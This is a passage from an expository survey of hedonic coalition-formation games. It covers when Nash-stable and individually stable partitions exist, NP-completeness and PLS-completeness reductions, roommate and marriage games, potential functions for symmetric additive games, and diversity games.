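| ¬q | – | True, False, p, ¬p | q, X, Y |
| True | – | p, ¬p, q, ¬q | False, X, Y |
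| False | – | p, ¬p, q, ¬q | True, X, Y |

Only the clause agents like anybody, and they like everybody in their "Likes" column equally. Both clause agents want to join True, who would rather be alone than with them. But a clause agent finds its own literals unacceptable, so it won't join True if any of those literals is with True.

The formula holds if p is true and q is false. The corresponding partition is

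{True, p, ¬q}, {False, ¬p, q}, {X, Y}.

X won't join True because p is there, and Y won't because ¬q is there. Neither will join False. Every other agent likes nobody and is in a coalition as good as being alone, so it can't do better by moving, and the partition is Nash stable.

If we instead make both p and q true, the second clause fails. True is then in a coalition with p and q. Y likes all three, so Y would join them, and they would then want to leave.

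The general proof uses the same idea. In a Nash-stable partition, no agent shares a coalition with an agent it finds unacceptable. True's coalition therefore contains only True and literals, and never both a variable and its negation. We set the literals in that coalition to true and give any remaining variables either value.

Suppose some clause has no literal in True's coalition. The clause agent then likes everybody in that coalition. It is currently alone or with other clause agents, since everybody else finds it unacceptable. Joining True would give it both a better best companion and a better worst companion, so it would move under either rule. This contradicts stability, so every clause has a true literal.

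Aziz and colleagues showed that the problem remains NP-complete for both rules when rankings have no ties. They traced the hardness to the fact that, under both rules, one unacceptable member makes the whole coalition unacceptable.

If the same game used best-member preferences, X would join True even if p were there, so the literals could no longer keep X out. All the agents X likes are loners, and X would pursue them whatever the formula is. The game would therefore have no Nash-stable partition even when the formula can be satisfied, so it couldn't be used to solve the satisfiability problem.

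The general hardness theorem of Peters and Elkind has a similar condition, that one enemy outweighs one friend. Best-member preferences don't meet this condition, because an agent with such preferences would accept any number of enemies to be with one friend.

### Tied favorites

Ties among favorites, like spoilers, can make the problem hard. Aziz and colleagues left open whether their algorithm for best-member preferences could be extended to agents with several equally good favorites, and their 2012 summary still listed the question as open. If every agent likes somebody, putting everyone together is stable even with ties. But a short reduction shows that, when ties are allowed, a single loner is enough to make the problem NP-complete.

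Ties make coalition size matter. In a Nash-stable partition, each agent that likes anybody must be with one of its favorites, since otherwise it could join a favorite's coalition. An agent with favorites in different coalitions also wants to be in the smallest coalition it can share with one of them.

The reduction starts with a graph whose vertices are red, green or blue, with links only between vertices of different colors. Deciding whether the vertices can be divided into triangles, or groups of three mutually linked vertices, is NP-complete. The reduction then turns each vertex into an agent and adds a loner, a decoy and the decoy's partner. Each agent finds everyone outside its list unacceptable.

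| Agent | Favorites, all equally good |
|---|---|
| Red | The decoy and the agent's green neighbors |
| Green | The decoy and the agent's blue neighbors |
| Blue | The decoy and the agent's red neighbors |
| Decoy | The loner and the partner |
| Partner | The decoy |
| Loner | Nobody |

Suppose this game has a Nash-stable partition. The loner is alone, so the decoy could form a pair with it. The decoy must therefore already be in a pair with a favorite, and the partner is the only favorite available.

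Every colored agent could join this pair and be in a group of three with a favorite, the decoy, so it must already be with a favorite in a group of at most three. This favorite isn't the decoy, so each red agent is with a green neighbor, each green agent with a blue neighbor, and each blue agent with a red neighbor. A group of at most three can satisfy this only if it is a triangle.

Conversely, if the graph can be divided into triangles, the triangles, the decoy's pair and the loner form a Nash-stable partition. A colored agent who joined the decoy would still be in a group of three, and one who joined another triangle would be in a group of four. The decoy is indifferent between its partner and the loner.

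### Marriages and roommates

In a roommate game, agents rank possible partners and reject any group of more than two. A marriage game is a roommate game in which agents are split into two sides and accept partners only from the other side. In both games, an agent can benefit from a Nash deviation only by leaving a partner to be alone or by joining someone who is alone.

Most researchers studying these games look for pairings in which no two agents prefer each other to what they have. Every marriage game has such a pairing, and an algorithm published by Gale and Shapley in 1962 finds one quickly. By contrast, Aziz (2013) proved in *Stable Marriage and Roommate Problems with Individual-based Stability* that deciding whether a marriage game has a Nash-stable partition is NP-complete.

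The proof uses matchings, which are sets of graph links with no shared endpoints. A matching is maximal if no other link can be added to it. Deciding whether a graph has a maximal matching with at most k links is NP-complete, even if the vertices form two sets, A and B, of size n, and every link joins a vertex in A to one in B.

Aziz turns the vertices into agents and adds n − k suitors and one recluse:

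| Agent | Possible partners, best first |
|---|---|
| Agent in A | Its neighbors in B, then the suitors |
| Agent in B | Its neighbors in A |
| Suitor | Any agent in A or the recluse, all equally good |
| Recluse | Nobody |

No suitor can be alone in a Nash-stable partition, because it would join the recluse. Each of the n − k suitors must therefore be with an agent in A, which leaves at most k agents in A to be with their neighbors. The pairs of neighbors form a matching with at most k links. The matching is maximal, because an agent in A would leave a suitor for any neighbor who was alone. Conversely, if such a matching exists, pairing the suitors with unmatched agents in A gives a Nash-stable partition.

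For example, suppose a₁ is linked to b₁ and b₂, a₂ is linked only to b₂, and k = 1. There is one suitor, and

{a₁, b₂}, {a₂, suitor}, {b₁}, {recluse}

is Nash stable. Agent a₂ would rather be with b₂, who isn't alone. If we paired a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, both agents in A would have a neighbor, but the suitor would be alone and would pursue the recluse.

The preferences in this proof contain ties, and Aziz asked whether the problem becomes easier without them. Peters and Elkind showed that it remains NP-complete.

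The other results concern agents who find all possible partners acceptable, and moves that others can veto. The table gives the numbers of steps as orders of magnitude.

| Required of the partition | Marriage games | Roommate games |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stable | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nash stable, if all possible partners are acceptable | Always exists, n² steps | May not exist, n⁴ steps to decide |
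| Individually stable | Always exists, n² steps | NP-complete |
| Contractually Nash stable | Always exists, n² steps | Always exists, n² steps |

Aziz finds an individually stable partition in a marriage game by breaking ties between having a partner and being alone in favor of the partner, then running the Gale–Shapley algorithm. One side proposes in order of preference, and each agent on the other side keeps the best proposal so far. Without this tie-breaking, an agent might reject a proposal that it has no reason to veto.

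In the resulting partition, an agent may still want to join another agent who is alone, but the lone agent would veto the move because it finds the newcomer unacceptable. If acceptability is mutual, this can't happen, because the newcomer would also find the lone agent unacceptable and wouldn't want to join it. The partition is then also Nash stable. As with top responsiveness, mutuality rules out the one-sided desires to join that prevent stability, but here it only concerns who is acceptable, not who is best.

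In roommate games, mutual acceptability doesn't guarantee that a Nash-stable partition exists. If all agents find one another acceptable and their number is even, any division into pairs is Nash stable because no agent is alone for another to join. If the number is odd, someone must be left over, and others may prefer that agent to their partners.

The algorithm tries each agent i as the one left over. It links two other agents if neither of them prefers i to the other, then checks whether everyone except i can be paired using these links. Each check takes on the order of n³ steps, so checking all n agents takes on the order of n⁴. No choice of i works for the earlier ring of three agents, in which each prefers the next. If agent 3 instead preferred agent 2 to agent 1, we could leave out agent 1.

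With an exit veto, roommate games always have a stable partition, which the agents reach by starting alone and making permitted moves. An agent who joins a partner it likes can stop that partner from leaving. The partner may then be worse off than it would be alone, so the partition need not be individually rational. Aziz left open how hard it is to find a stable partition that is also individually rational.

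### When some coalitions cannot be compared

Best-member and worst-member preferences produce complete rankings of coalitions by ignoring most of their members. If agent 1 likes agents 2, 3 and 4 in that order, it may still reasonably prefer either {1, 2} or {1, 3, 4}. In 2015, Jérôme Lang, Jörg Rothe and three co-authors proposed a model that leaves such comparisons open.

Kerkmann, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Hedonic Games with Ordinal Preferences and Thresholds*, describe the model in detail. Each agent divides the others into friends, enemies and neutral agents, and ranks its friends and its enemies. It likes coalition C at least as much as coalition D if both of the following hold:

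- For each friend in D, C contains a different friend who is at least as good.
- For each enemy in C, D contains a different enemy who is at least as bad.

Neutral agents don't affect how an agent compares coalitions. Adding a friend makes a coalition better and adding an enemy makes it worse, but if one of each is added, the agent can't compare the result with the original. An algorithm can compare two coalitions quickly by sorting the friends in each from best to worst and the enemies from worst to best, then comparing the corresponding lists position by position.

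Nash stability depends on comparisons that may be missing, so there are two versions of it. A partition is possibly Nash stable if some way of filling in all the missing comparisons makes it Nash stable, and necessarily Nash stable if every way does. The resulting rankings must be transitive and consistent with the known comparisons.

In one example from the paper, agents 1 and 2 are friends and are both neutral toward agent 3. Agent 3 regards agent 1 as a friend and agent 2 as an enemy. Agents 1 and 2 must be together in any stable partition, which leaves two candidates:

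- {1, 2}, {3} is Nash stable if agent 3 likes being alone at least as much as being with both others.
- {1, 2, 3} is Nash stable if agent 3 likes being with both others at least as much as being alone.

Both partitions are possibly but not necessarily Nash stable. For each preference agent 3 could have, some partition is stable, but an organizer who doesn't know that preference can't choose a partition that is certain to be stable.

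We can check in polynomial time whether a given partition is possibly or necessarily Nash stable. For each agent and each possible move, we compare the agent's present coalition with the new one. The partition is necessarily Nash stable if every new coalition can be compared with the present one and none is better. It is possibly Nash stable if no new coalition is definitely better, because we can then rank each agent's present coalition above all those it can't be compared with, without creating a contradiction.

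Deciding whether a possibly Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a necessarily Nash-stable one exists. The 2015 paper showed this for necessary stability, and Kerkmann and Rothe (2019) showed it for possible stability in *Stability in FEN-Hedonic Games for Single-Player Deviations*.

For possible stability, the proof of Kerkmann and colleagues relies on a choice between more friends and better friends. It translates exact cover by 3-sets, with 3m elements. There are three kinds of agents:

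- A chain of 3m − 1 agents. Each has the next one as its only friend, and the last has no friends. They are neutral toward the rest of the chain and regard everybody else as enemies.
- A similar chain of 3m − 2 agents for each set. These agents are also neutral toward the agents for the set's three elements.
- One agent for each element. Its best friends are those in the first chain, followed by the agents for every set that contains the element, and then the other element agents. Everybody else is an enemy.

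Each chain must stay together, because every member except the last follows its only friend. The last member would leave if an enemy joined, so the first chain accepts no outsiders, and a set's chain accepts only the set's own elements.

An element agent can always move to the first chain and have 3m − 1 of its best friends. It certainly prefers this to any coalition with at most 3m − 1 friends of lower rank, so it can stay in another coalition only if it has at least 3m friends there. The only such coalition consists of a set's chain and all three elements of that set, which gives each element agent (3m − 2) + 2 = 3m friends. A possibly Nash-stable partition therefore requires an exact cover.

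In the earlier example with elements a to f, the sets {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} form an exact cover, and the remaining set is {c, d, e}. The first chain has five agents, and each set has a chain of four. We can group each covering set's elements with that set's chain and leave each of the other two chains by itself. Agent a then has six friends. It could move to the first chain and have five friends it likes better, but the two coalitions can't be compared, so it possibly prefers to stay.

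The difficulty remains when a fixed rule fills in the missing comparisons. *FEN-Hedonic Games with Distance-Based Preferences* (Rey and Rey, 2022) uses such a rule for agents who each know only a limited number of others. The rule represents each coalition as a ranking from the agent's point of view and counts the swaps of adjacent entries that separate it from the agent's own ranking. The agent prefers the coalition with fewer swaps, so any two coalitions can be compared. Checking whether a partition is Nash stable then takes linear time, but deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is still NP-complete.

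## When does a potential function guarantee a stable partition?

In an additively separable game, the numbers that agents give one another determine how many good companions make up for a bad one, which a ranking of individuals doesn't. If every pair of agents give each other the same number, a Nash-stable partition always exists, because every Nash deviation raises the agents' total value, which can't rise forever. Reaching a stable partition may still take an impractical number of moves.

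### Symmetric weights

Let vᵢ(j) be the number that agent i gives to agent j. Agent i's utility for a coalition S is

uᵢ(S) = the sum of vᵢ(j) over all other members j of S,

so being alone has utility 0. An agent's ranking of coalitions is additively separable if some choice of numbers produces it. The game is symmetric if vᵢ(j) = vⱼ(i) for every two agents. We can then write w(i, j) for the shared number and draw the game as a graph with weighted links.

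Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that every symmetric game of this kind has a Nash-stable partition. The proof uses a potential function Φ(π), the sum of w(i, j) over all pairs of agents who share a coalition in π. Suppose agent i leaves coalition S to join T. Only pairs that include i change, so Φ loses i's weights with the agents left behind and gains i's weights with the members of T:

Φ(after) − Φ(before) = uᵢ(T ∪ {i}) − uᵢ(S).

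The right-hand side is the mover's gain, so every Nash deviation raises Φ. A partition with the highest possible Φ therefore has no Nash deviation, and such a partition exists because there are finitely many partitions. The agents also can never return to an earlier partition, so they reach a stable one whatever order they move in.

Each weight counts toward two agents' utilities, so total utility is 2Φ and rises by twice the mover's gain. Together, the other agents gain exactly as much as the mover, although some may lose.

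### A game with four agents

Suppose four agents have these weights:

- w(1, 2) = 3, w(2, 3) = 4 and w(3, 4) = 3
- w(1, 3) = −2, w(2, 4) = −2 and w(1, 4) = −1

If they all start alone, three moves lead to a stable partition.

| Move | Partition after the move | Mover's gain | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | – | 0 |
| Agent 2 joins agent 3 | {1}, {2, 3}, {4} | 4 | 4 |
| Agent 1 joins agents 2 and 3 | {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 1 | 5 |
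| Agent 3 joins agent 4 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1 | 6 |

Every agent now has utility 3. Agent 2 still likes agent 3 best, but joining agents 3 and 4 would give it only 4 − 2 = 2. No partition has a Φ higher than 6.

The partition with all four agents together is also Nash stable, with Φ = 5. Agents 2 and 3 have utility 5 there, and agents 1 and 4 have utility 0, which is what they would get alone. To reach Φ = 6 from there, two agents would have to leave together. The other 13 partitions are unstable. In general, the Nash-stable partitions of a symmetric game are the local maxima of Φ, where no single agent's move raises Φ.

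### How many moves does it take?

Suppose all weights are integers between −W and W. Each deviation then raises Φ by at least 1. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of agents, so Φ lies between −Wn(n − 1)/2 and Wn(n − 1)/2. The agents therefore make at most Wn(n − 1) moves, or half as many if they all start alone, where Φ = 0. For example, 50 agents who start alone, with weights between −10 and 10, make at most 12,250 moves.

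This bound is polynomial in n if W is. For example, in the games with mutual friends and enemies, a weight of n for each friend and −1 for each enemy represents appreciation of friends, so 50 agents who start alone need at most 61,250 moves.

Large weights can make the bound grow exponentially with the input's length, because storing W takes only about log₂ W binary digits and each extra digit doubles both W and the bound. With 50 agents and weights up to 2⁵⁰, each weight takes about 50 binary digits, but the bound is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ moves. At a billion moves per second, that many would take more than 40 years.

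### Why finding a local maximum may be hard

A cleverer algorithm might avoid making all these moves. Computer scientists use a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search, to argue that no algorithm is likely to be fast in every case. A search problem belongs to PLS if an algorithm can, in polynomial time, produce a first solution, calculate the value of any solution, and find a better neighboring solution or confirm that there is none. In a symmetric game, the solutions are partitions, their value is Φ, and two partitions are neighbors if they differ by one agent's move.

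The goal in a PLS problem is to find any local optimum. A PLS problem is PLS-complete if we can translate every other PLS problem into it in polynomial time, and translate its local optima back into local optima of the original problem.

Gairing and Savani observed in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (2015) that finding a Nash-stable partition in these games is PLS-complete. They start from a game in which each agent must join one of two parties and wants to maximize the sum of its weights with the other members of its party. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a stable choice of parties is PLS-complete, even if all weights are negative. But in a hedonic game with only negative weights, the partition that puts each agent in its own coalition is stable.

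The translation therefore has to force the agents into exactly two coalitions. Gairing and Savani do this by adding two agents, which they call supernodes:

1. Each original agent has the same positive weight B with both supernodes, and B is larger than the sizes of all the original weights added together.
2. The supernodes have a negative weight with each other that is large enough to separate them, even if every original agent is with them.
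3. Every original agent then joins one of the supernodes, because B outweighs everything else.
4. Since B is the same on both sides, the original weights decide which supernode an agent prefers.

For the graph with four agents, B = 16 and a weight of −65 between the supernodes are enough. The stable partitions of the larger game correspond exactly to the stable choices of parties.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PLS-complete problem, but these problems are probably not NP-hard. If one were, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a proof that a computer can check quickly, as every "yes" answer does, and most computer scientists doubt this. The bound on moves makes symmetric games with small weights easy, so in the hard ones some weights are exponentially larger than others.

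### Giving other agents a say

If other agents can block some moves, fewer moves are possible, so every Nash-stable partition remains stable. Finding a stable partition may also become easier, depending on who can block which moves. Gairing and Savani considered vetoes, votes and tests based on the members' total utility. Only agents who have a nonzero weight with the mover can vote.

| Conditions for a move | Finding a stable partition |
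|---|---|
| None (Nash stability) | PLS-complete |
| Nobody in the joined coalition loses (individual stability) | PLS-complete |
| The joined coalition votes in favor | PLS-complete |
| Neither coalition's remaining members lose in total | PLS-complete |
| Nobody in the abandoned coalition loses (contractual Nash stability) | Polynomial, at most 2n moves |
| Nobody in either coalition loses | Polynomial, at most n moves if all start alone |
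| Nobody in the joined coalition loses, and the abandoned coalition passes a vote or does not lose in total | Polynomial, at most n moves if all start alone |
| More than half of the voters approve in each coalition | Polynomial, at most n(n − 1) moves |

An exit veto makes the problem easy because liking is mutual. If an agent would gain by joining a coalition in which it likes nobody, it would do at least as well alone, so we can move it out alone instead. Every agent who joins a coalition then likes someone there, who likes it back. Each can veto the other's exit, so neither moves again. Each agent can go off alone at most once and join others at most once, which gives the limit of 2n moves, or 100 for 50 agents, however large the weights are.

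The reverse holds in Boolean games, where the exit veto makes the existence problem NP-complete and the entry veto makes a stable partition easy to find. In symmetric additive games, an entry veto alone does not stop an agent from leaving friends for better ones, and long sequences of moves remain possible.

Mutual liking also connects stability with fairness. Pagano and Schlenga (2026) proved that, in symmetric games, even partitions that only approximately maximize Nash welfare, a measure from economics that balances total utility against equality, are contractually Nash stable. An agent with positive utility cannot leave its coalition because it likes at least one companion, who likes it back and would veto its exit.

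Majority votes in both coalitions work for another reason. Each move raises the number of positive weights inside coalitions minus the number of negative ones by at least 1, because the mover leaves behind more negative than positive weights, finds more positive than negative ones, or both. This difference doesn't depend on how large the weights are and always lies between −n(n − 1)/2 and n(n − 1)/2. Gairing and Savani left open the case where only the abandoned coalition votes, but they proved that it is PLS-complete if at most k coalitions are allowed, for any fixed k ≥ 2.

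### What is lost without symmetry

The two-agent pursuit is an additive game in which agent 1 values agent 2 at −1 and agent 2 values agent 1 at 1. Additive separability alone therefore doesn't guarantee a Nash-stable partition.

Mutual likes and dislikes do not guarantee a Nash-stable partition in additive games, either. Suppose five agents form a ring, and each assigns a value of 2 to the next agent, 1 to the previous one and −4 to the others. All likes and dislikes are mutual, but neighbors value each other by different amounts. An agent would leave any group with a member it dislikes, so only pairs of neighbors can last, and no partition is Nash stable, as in the earlier rings with an odd number of agents. Mutual wanting was enough under top responsiveness, but the guarantee in additive games also requires any two agents to value each other equally.

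Deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete when preferences need not be symmetric. Sung and Dimitrov prove this by reducing from exact cover by 3-sets, with each element in at most three sets. Their reduction creates a loner and a pursuer as players for each element, and a host for each set.

| Agent | Positive numbers it gives |
|---|---|
| Loner for an element | None |
| Pursuer for an element | 16 to its loner, 13 to the host of each set containing the element, 2 to the pursuer for each element that shares a set with it |
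| Host for a set | 1 to each pursuer for the set's three elements |

All other numbers are −42. In a Nash-stable partition, every loner is alone, so each pursuer could get 16 by joining its loner. A host stays only with pursuers for its own set, because anyone else would lower its utility by 42 and it can gain at most 3.

A pursuer in a host's group gets 13 + 2 + 2 = 17 if the other two pursuers for that set are there, and at most 15 if one is missing. In a group without a host, it shares sets with at most six other pursuers and gets at most 12. It therefore stays away from its loner only in a complete group of a host and three pursuers. The sets with complete groups form an exact cover. Conversely, an exact cover gives a stable partition in which all the pursuers are in such groups and every other player is alone.

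With the earlier elements a to f and sets {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {d, e, f}, this game has 15 agents. The groups for {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} are stable, and the host for {c, d, e} stays alone.

The proof uses the same few numbers however many agents there are, so small numbers don't make the problem easy here, as they do in symmetric games. Olsen (2007), in *Nash Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games Is NP-Hard*, had already proved that the existence problem is NP-complete, but by reduction from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is hard only if the numbers are large.

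### When nobody dislikes anybody

If no agent assigns a negative value to another, the partition that puts everyone in one coalition is Nash stable, whether or not the game is symmetric. The existence problem is then trivial, but an organizer may want several groups.

Olsen showed that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition with more than one coalition exists is NP-complete, even for symmetric games with no negative weights. The same holds for individual stability, because nobody in these games objects to a newcomer.

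*Nash Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Community Structures* (Olsen, 2009) connects this problem with the search for communities in networks. If each link has weight 1, a partition is Nash stable when every agent has at least as many links within its own group as to any other group. For example, two triangles joined by a single link form two stable communities. If everyone is linked to everyone else, no division into two or more groups is stable, because an agent in a smallest group would have more links in any other group.

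The potential is little help in finding communities, because it is highest when all players are in one coalition, and the partitions of interest are usually lower local maxima.

### Values for whole teams

Under additive preferences, how well three agents work together depends only on how well each pair does. Suksompong removes this restriction by also giving values to larger sets, as in the three-agent game in the first section, where each pair was worth 1 and the triple −10. Symmetric additive games are the special case in which all sets of three or more are worth 0.

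Suksompong calls these games subset-neutral because every member of a set gets the same value from it. For example, a police department might divide its officers into subdivisions and form teams within each one for individual cases. An officer's utility is the sum of the values of their teams.

The potential is now the sum of the values of all sets that lie within a single coalition. When an agent moves, only sets containing that agent enter or leave the sum, so the potential again rises by exactly the agent's gain. A Nash-stable partition therefore always exists.

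With larger teams, the potential is no longer half of total utility, because the value of a triple counts three times in total utility and once in the potential. Suppose the pair {1, 2} is worth 0 to each member, the pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} are each worth −3, and the triple adds 5. When all three agents are together, agents 1 and 2 each get −3 + 5 = 2 and agent 3 gets −3 − 3 + 5 = −1. The total of 3 is the highest possible, but agent 3 would leave to get 0 alone. The potential is −1 for this partition and 0 for {1, 2}, {3}, which is stable.

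The shared values are essential. If each agent could have its own values for sets, the format could express every hedonic game, including those with no stable partition. It isn't enough for agents to share a ranking of coalitions, as another of Suksompong's examples shows:

{1, 2} ≻ {1} ≻ {2} ≻ {1, 2, 3} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {3}.

All three agents use this ranking for the coalitions they belong to. Agent 3 always prefers company to being alone, but any agent in a coalition with it would rather be alone, so no partition is Nash stable.

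*Coalition formation games with separable preferences* (Burani and Zwicker, 2003) also shows that stable partitions exist under conditions weaker than additive separability with symmetry.

### Limits on group size

A teacher who divides students into project groups may want every group to have between four and seven members. Sometimes no division meets such limits, as when eight students must form groups of five to seven. When a suitable division exists, *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* shows that the effect of symmetry depends on whether students may leave a group when doing so would make it too small.

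If they may not, symmetry still guarantees a Nash-stable partition. We can choose a permitted partition with the highest Φ. Any permitted move leads to another permitted partition, which can't have a higher Φ, so nobody gains by moving.

If students may leave such a group, a stable partition is no longer guaranteed. Suppose four students must form groups of two or three, so they have to split into two pairs. One student is popular and has weight 1 with each of the others, and all other weights are 0. Either student in the other pair would gain by joining the popular student's pair. The popular student would also gain, and the other two students would be indifferent, so nobody would veto the move. No permitted partition is therefore stable, even if students can veto both entry and exit.

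A minimum group size also weakens stability, because students can't choose to work alone. If they all dislike one another and must work in groups of two or three, any division into pairs is Nash stable, even though everyone would rather be alone.

When coalitions can have at most two members and there is no minimum size, a simple algorithm works for symmetric weights. It repeatedly pairs the two remaining agents with the largest positive weight and stops when no positive weight is left. A paired agent can only leave its partner for someone who is alone, and anyone still alone was available when the pair formed, so they cannot offer a larger weight.

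Without symmetry, a maximum coalition size of two gives a roommate game, so the earlier roommate results apply. With any larger maximum, deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete for Nash stability, individual stability and contractual Nash stability. If coalitions must also have a minimum size of at least two, deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete whenever the maximum is at least four and larger than the minimum. The case where every coalition must have two or three members remains open.

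With vetoes on both entry and exit, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a stable partition for any upper limit on coalition size, even without symmetry. It corrects an algorithm for games without size limits from *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games* (Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, 2010). In the earlier algorithm, an agent might choose a coalition before one of its friends joined a different one. For example, agent 3 might join agent 1, whom it values at 3, over agent 2, whom it values at 2. If agent 4, whom agent 3 also values at 2, then joined agent 2, agent 3 would prefer their coalition and might be able to move there without anyone objecting. The new algorithm lets an agent count the friends it could bring along when it chooses a coalition.

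### Potentials without utilities

The proofs use the weights, but agents need only their own rankings to decide whether to move. If some small symmetric weights are consistent with everybody's rankings, an algorithm with a preference oracle can start with all agents alone and make any Nash deviation it finds until none remains, without knowing the weights. With 50 agents and weights of at most 10, it needs at most about 30 million comparisons, even if it checks every possible move each time.

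Symmetry may also be hidden by the scale of an agent's numbers. If we multiply all of agent 1's numbers by 10 in the four-agent game, agent 1 values agent 2 at 30, while agent 2 values agent 1 at 3. The rankings don't change, so the original Φ still rises with every deviation, and the same two partitions are Nash stable.

Rescaling can't make every game symmetric. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 all assign one another positive values, and each values the next agent in the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 more than the previous one. Then v₁(2) × v₂(3) × v₃(1) is larger than v₁(3) × v₂(1) × v₃(2). In a symmetric game these products are equal. Multiplying each agent's values by its own positive constant changes both products by the same factor, so it can't make them equal here.

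A potential can be defined without utilities. For strongly bottom-responsive agents with mutual avoidance, the number of pairs sharing a coalition is a potential, provided that everybody starts alone. More generally, if deviations can't cycle, each deviation lowers the number of other partitions the agents can reach through further deviations. The negative of this number is therefore a potential.

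But calculating such a potential could require searching an enormous number of partitions. The count of pairs gives a fast algorithm because it can rise at most n(n − 1)/2 times. A potential with exponentially many values proves that a stable partition exists but doesn't show how to reach one quickly. A potential also isn't necessary for existence, since agents who dislike crowding always have a stable assignment even though their moves can cycle.

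For symmetric additive games with large weights, a preference oracle doesn't avoid the difficulty. A polynomial-time algorithm that used only comparisons would also run in polynomial time on the written weights, so every problem in PLS could be solved in polynomial time.

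## What if agents care only about the size or makeup of their group?

In an additive game, agents care who is in their group. But someone choosing a seminar may care only about how many others attend, and someone choosing a neighborhood may care only about what share of the residents are like them. Such preferences don't guarantee a Nash-stable partition, but one often exists when all agents want the same thing, such as company like themselves or variety.

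### Preferences over size

Ballester's hardness result is for anonymous preferences in general, so the problem might be easier when preferences are more regular. Anonymous preferences are single-peaked if each agent has a favorite size and never prefers a size farther from it to a closer one on the same side. An agent whose favorite is 5 likes 4 at least as much as 3, and 6 at least as much as 7, but it may rank 4 and 7 in either order.

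The two-agent pursuit is single-peaked, so this restriction doesn't guarantee a Nash-stable partition. One may fail to exist even if everyone prefers a pair to being alone. Suppose four agents rank sizes as follows:

- agents 1 and 2: 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 4
- agents 3 and 4: 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1

| Coalition sizes | A Nash deviation |
|---|---|
| 4 | Agent 1 leaves to be alone |
| 3 and 1 | Agent 1 or 2 is in the group of three and leaves it to form a pair with the lone agent |
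| 2 and 2 | Agent 3 joins the other pair |
| 2, 1 and 1 | One lone agent joins the other |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | Any agent joins another |

If members can veto newcomers, the partition {1, 2}, {3, 4} is stable. Agents 3 and 4 would each like to join agents 1 and 2, who would refuse. Bogomolnaia and Jackson proved that every single-peaked anonymous game has an individually stable partition. They find one by starting with every agent alone and making permitted moves in a particular order. Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022), in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures*, showed that any order works, and that it takes O(n³) moves if rankings have no ties.

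Without single-peaked preferences, even an individually stable partition may not exist. Bogomolnaia and Jackson give an example with 63 agents. Brandt and colleagues found one with 15 and conjecture that no smaller example exists.

If all agents rank sizes the same way, a Nash-stable partition always exists, whether or not the ranking is single-peaked. Suksompong proved this by showing that these games are subset-neutral. A direct argument also gives a bound on the number of moves. Give each size s a whole number of points f(s) between 1 and n, with more points for better sizes. Score a coalition of size s as f(1) + f(2) + … + f(s), and add up the scores of all coalitions. When an agent moves from a coalition of size s to one that then has size t, the total loses f(s) and gains f(t), so every Nash deviation raises it by at least 1. The total lies between n and n², so the agents reach a Nash-stable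 partition after at most n(n − 1) moves, or 2,450 for 50 agents.

### Preferences over the mix of two types

At a conference dinner, some junior researchers want to relax with other juniors, while others want to meet senior people, and the seniors are similarly divided. *Hedonic Diversity Games* (Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi, 2019) models such situations with agents who are either red or blue. Each agent ranks coalitions by the fraction of members who share its color, so it is indifferent between being in a group of one red and two blue agents and being in a group of two red and four blue agents.

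Nash-stable partitions are easy to find if all agents have the same extreme preference about color. If they all want the largest possible share of their own color, leaving everyone alone is Nash stable. If they all want the smallest possible share and there are equally many agents of each color, any division into mixed pairs is Nash stable. But if there is one red agent who wants to be alone and one blue agent who wants to be with it, no partition is Nash stable, because the blue agent always joins and the red agent always leaves, as in the earlier two-agent example. These preferences are also single-peaked, so single-peakedness doesn't guarantee a Nash-stable partition here either.

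In *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games*, Boehmer and Elkind proved that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete, even if each agent likes at most four fractions. They translate exact cover by 3-sets into a game with these agents:

- A blue agent for each element.
- Red fillers for each set: five for the first set, seven for the second, 11 for the third, and so on through the odd numbers that aren't multiples of 3.
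- A red pursuer for each possible size of an all-blue group, who wants to be the only red agent in a group with that many blue agents.

The fillers for a set and the blue agents for its three elements like the mix of red and blue agents they would form together. For the first set, this mix is five red agents to three blue. No other blue agents like this mix, and no group with fewer than three blue agents can have it, because the number of fillers isn't a multiple of 3.

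In a Nash-stable partition, no group can be all blue, because a pursuer would join it. Each blue agent must therefore be in a group for one of its sets, together with the set's other two elements, and these sets form an exact cover. In the earlier example, with elements a to f and sets {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {d, e, f}, the game has 35 agents. The exact cover gives a stable partition with one group of 8, one group of 14 and 13 agents alone.

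The problem is easier when one color is rare. Suppose that only p of the n agents are blue. Boehmer and Elkind solve the problem in three stages:

1. Try every way to divide the blue agents into groups and every possible total size for each group. This fixes the mix in every group that contains a blue agent.
2. Each red agent can now tell which places it would be content with. A standard network-flow algorithm checks whether all red agents can have such places at once, either in the mixed groups or among red agents only.
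3. Divide the remaining red agents into all-red groups that no blue agent wants to join. The red agents are indifferent about how this is done, so only the group sizes matter.

The first stage has on the order of (np)ᵖ possibilities. For 50 agents, that is about 3.4 million if three are blue and about 10⁷⁷ if 25 are.

A better algorithm might confine the exponential growth to p, with a running time such as 2ᵖ × n³. Ganian, Hamm and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Hedonic Diversity Games*, showed that under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists. Their proof starts from a version of the group activity problem.

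### Vetoes and additional types

With two colors, individual stability is much easier to achieve. Bredereck and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for single-peaked preferences, and Boehmer and Elkind found a simpler one that works for all preferences:

1. Find the agents who like an even mix at least as much as being among their own color. Put equal numbers of red and blue ones into one coalition, as many as possible, and leave everyone else alone.
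2. Let a lone agent join the coalition if it wants to and no member objects. Repeat until nobody else can join.

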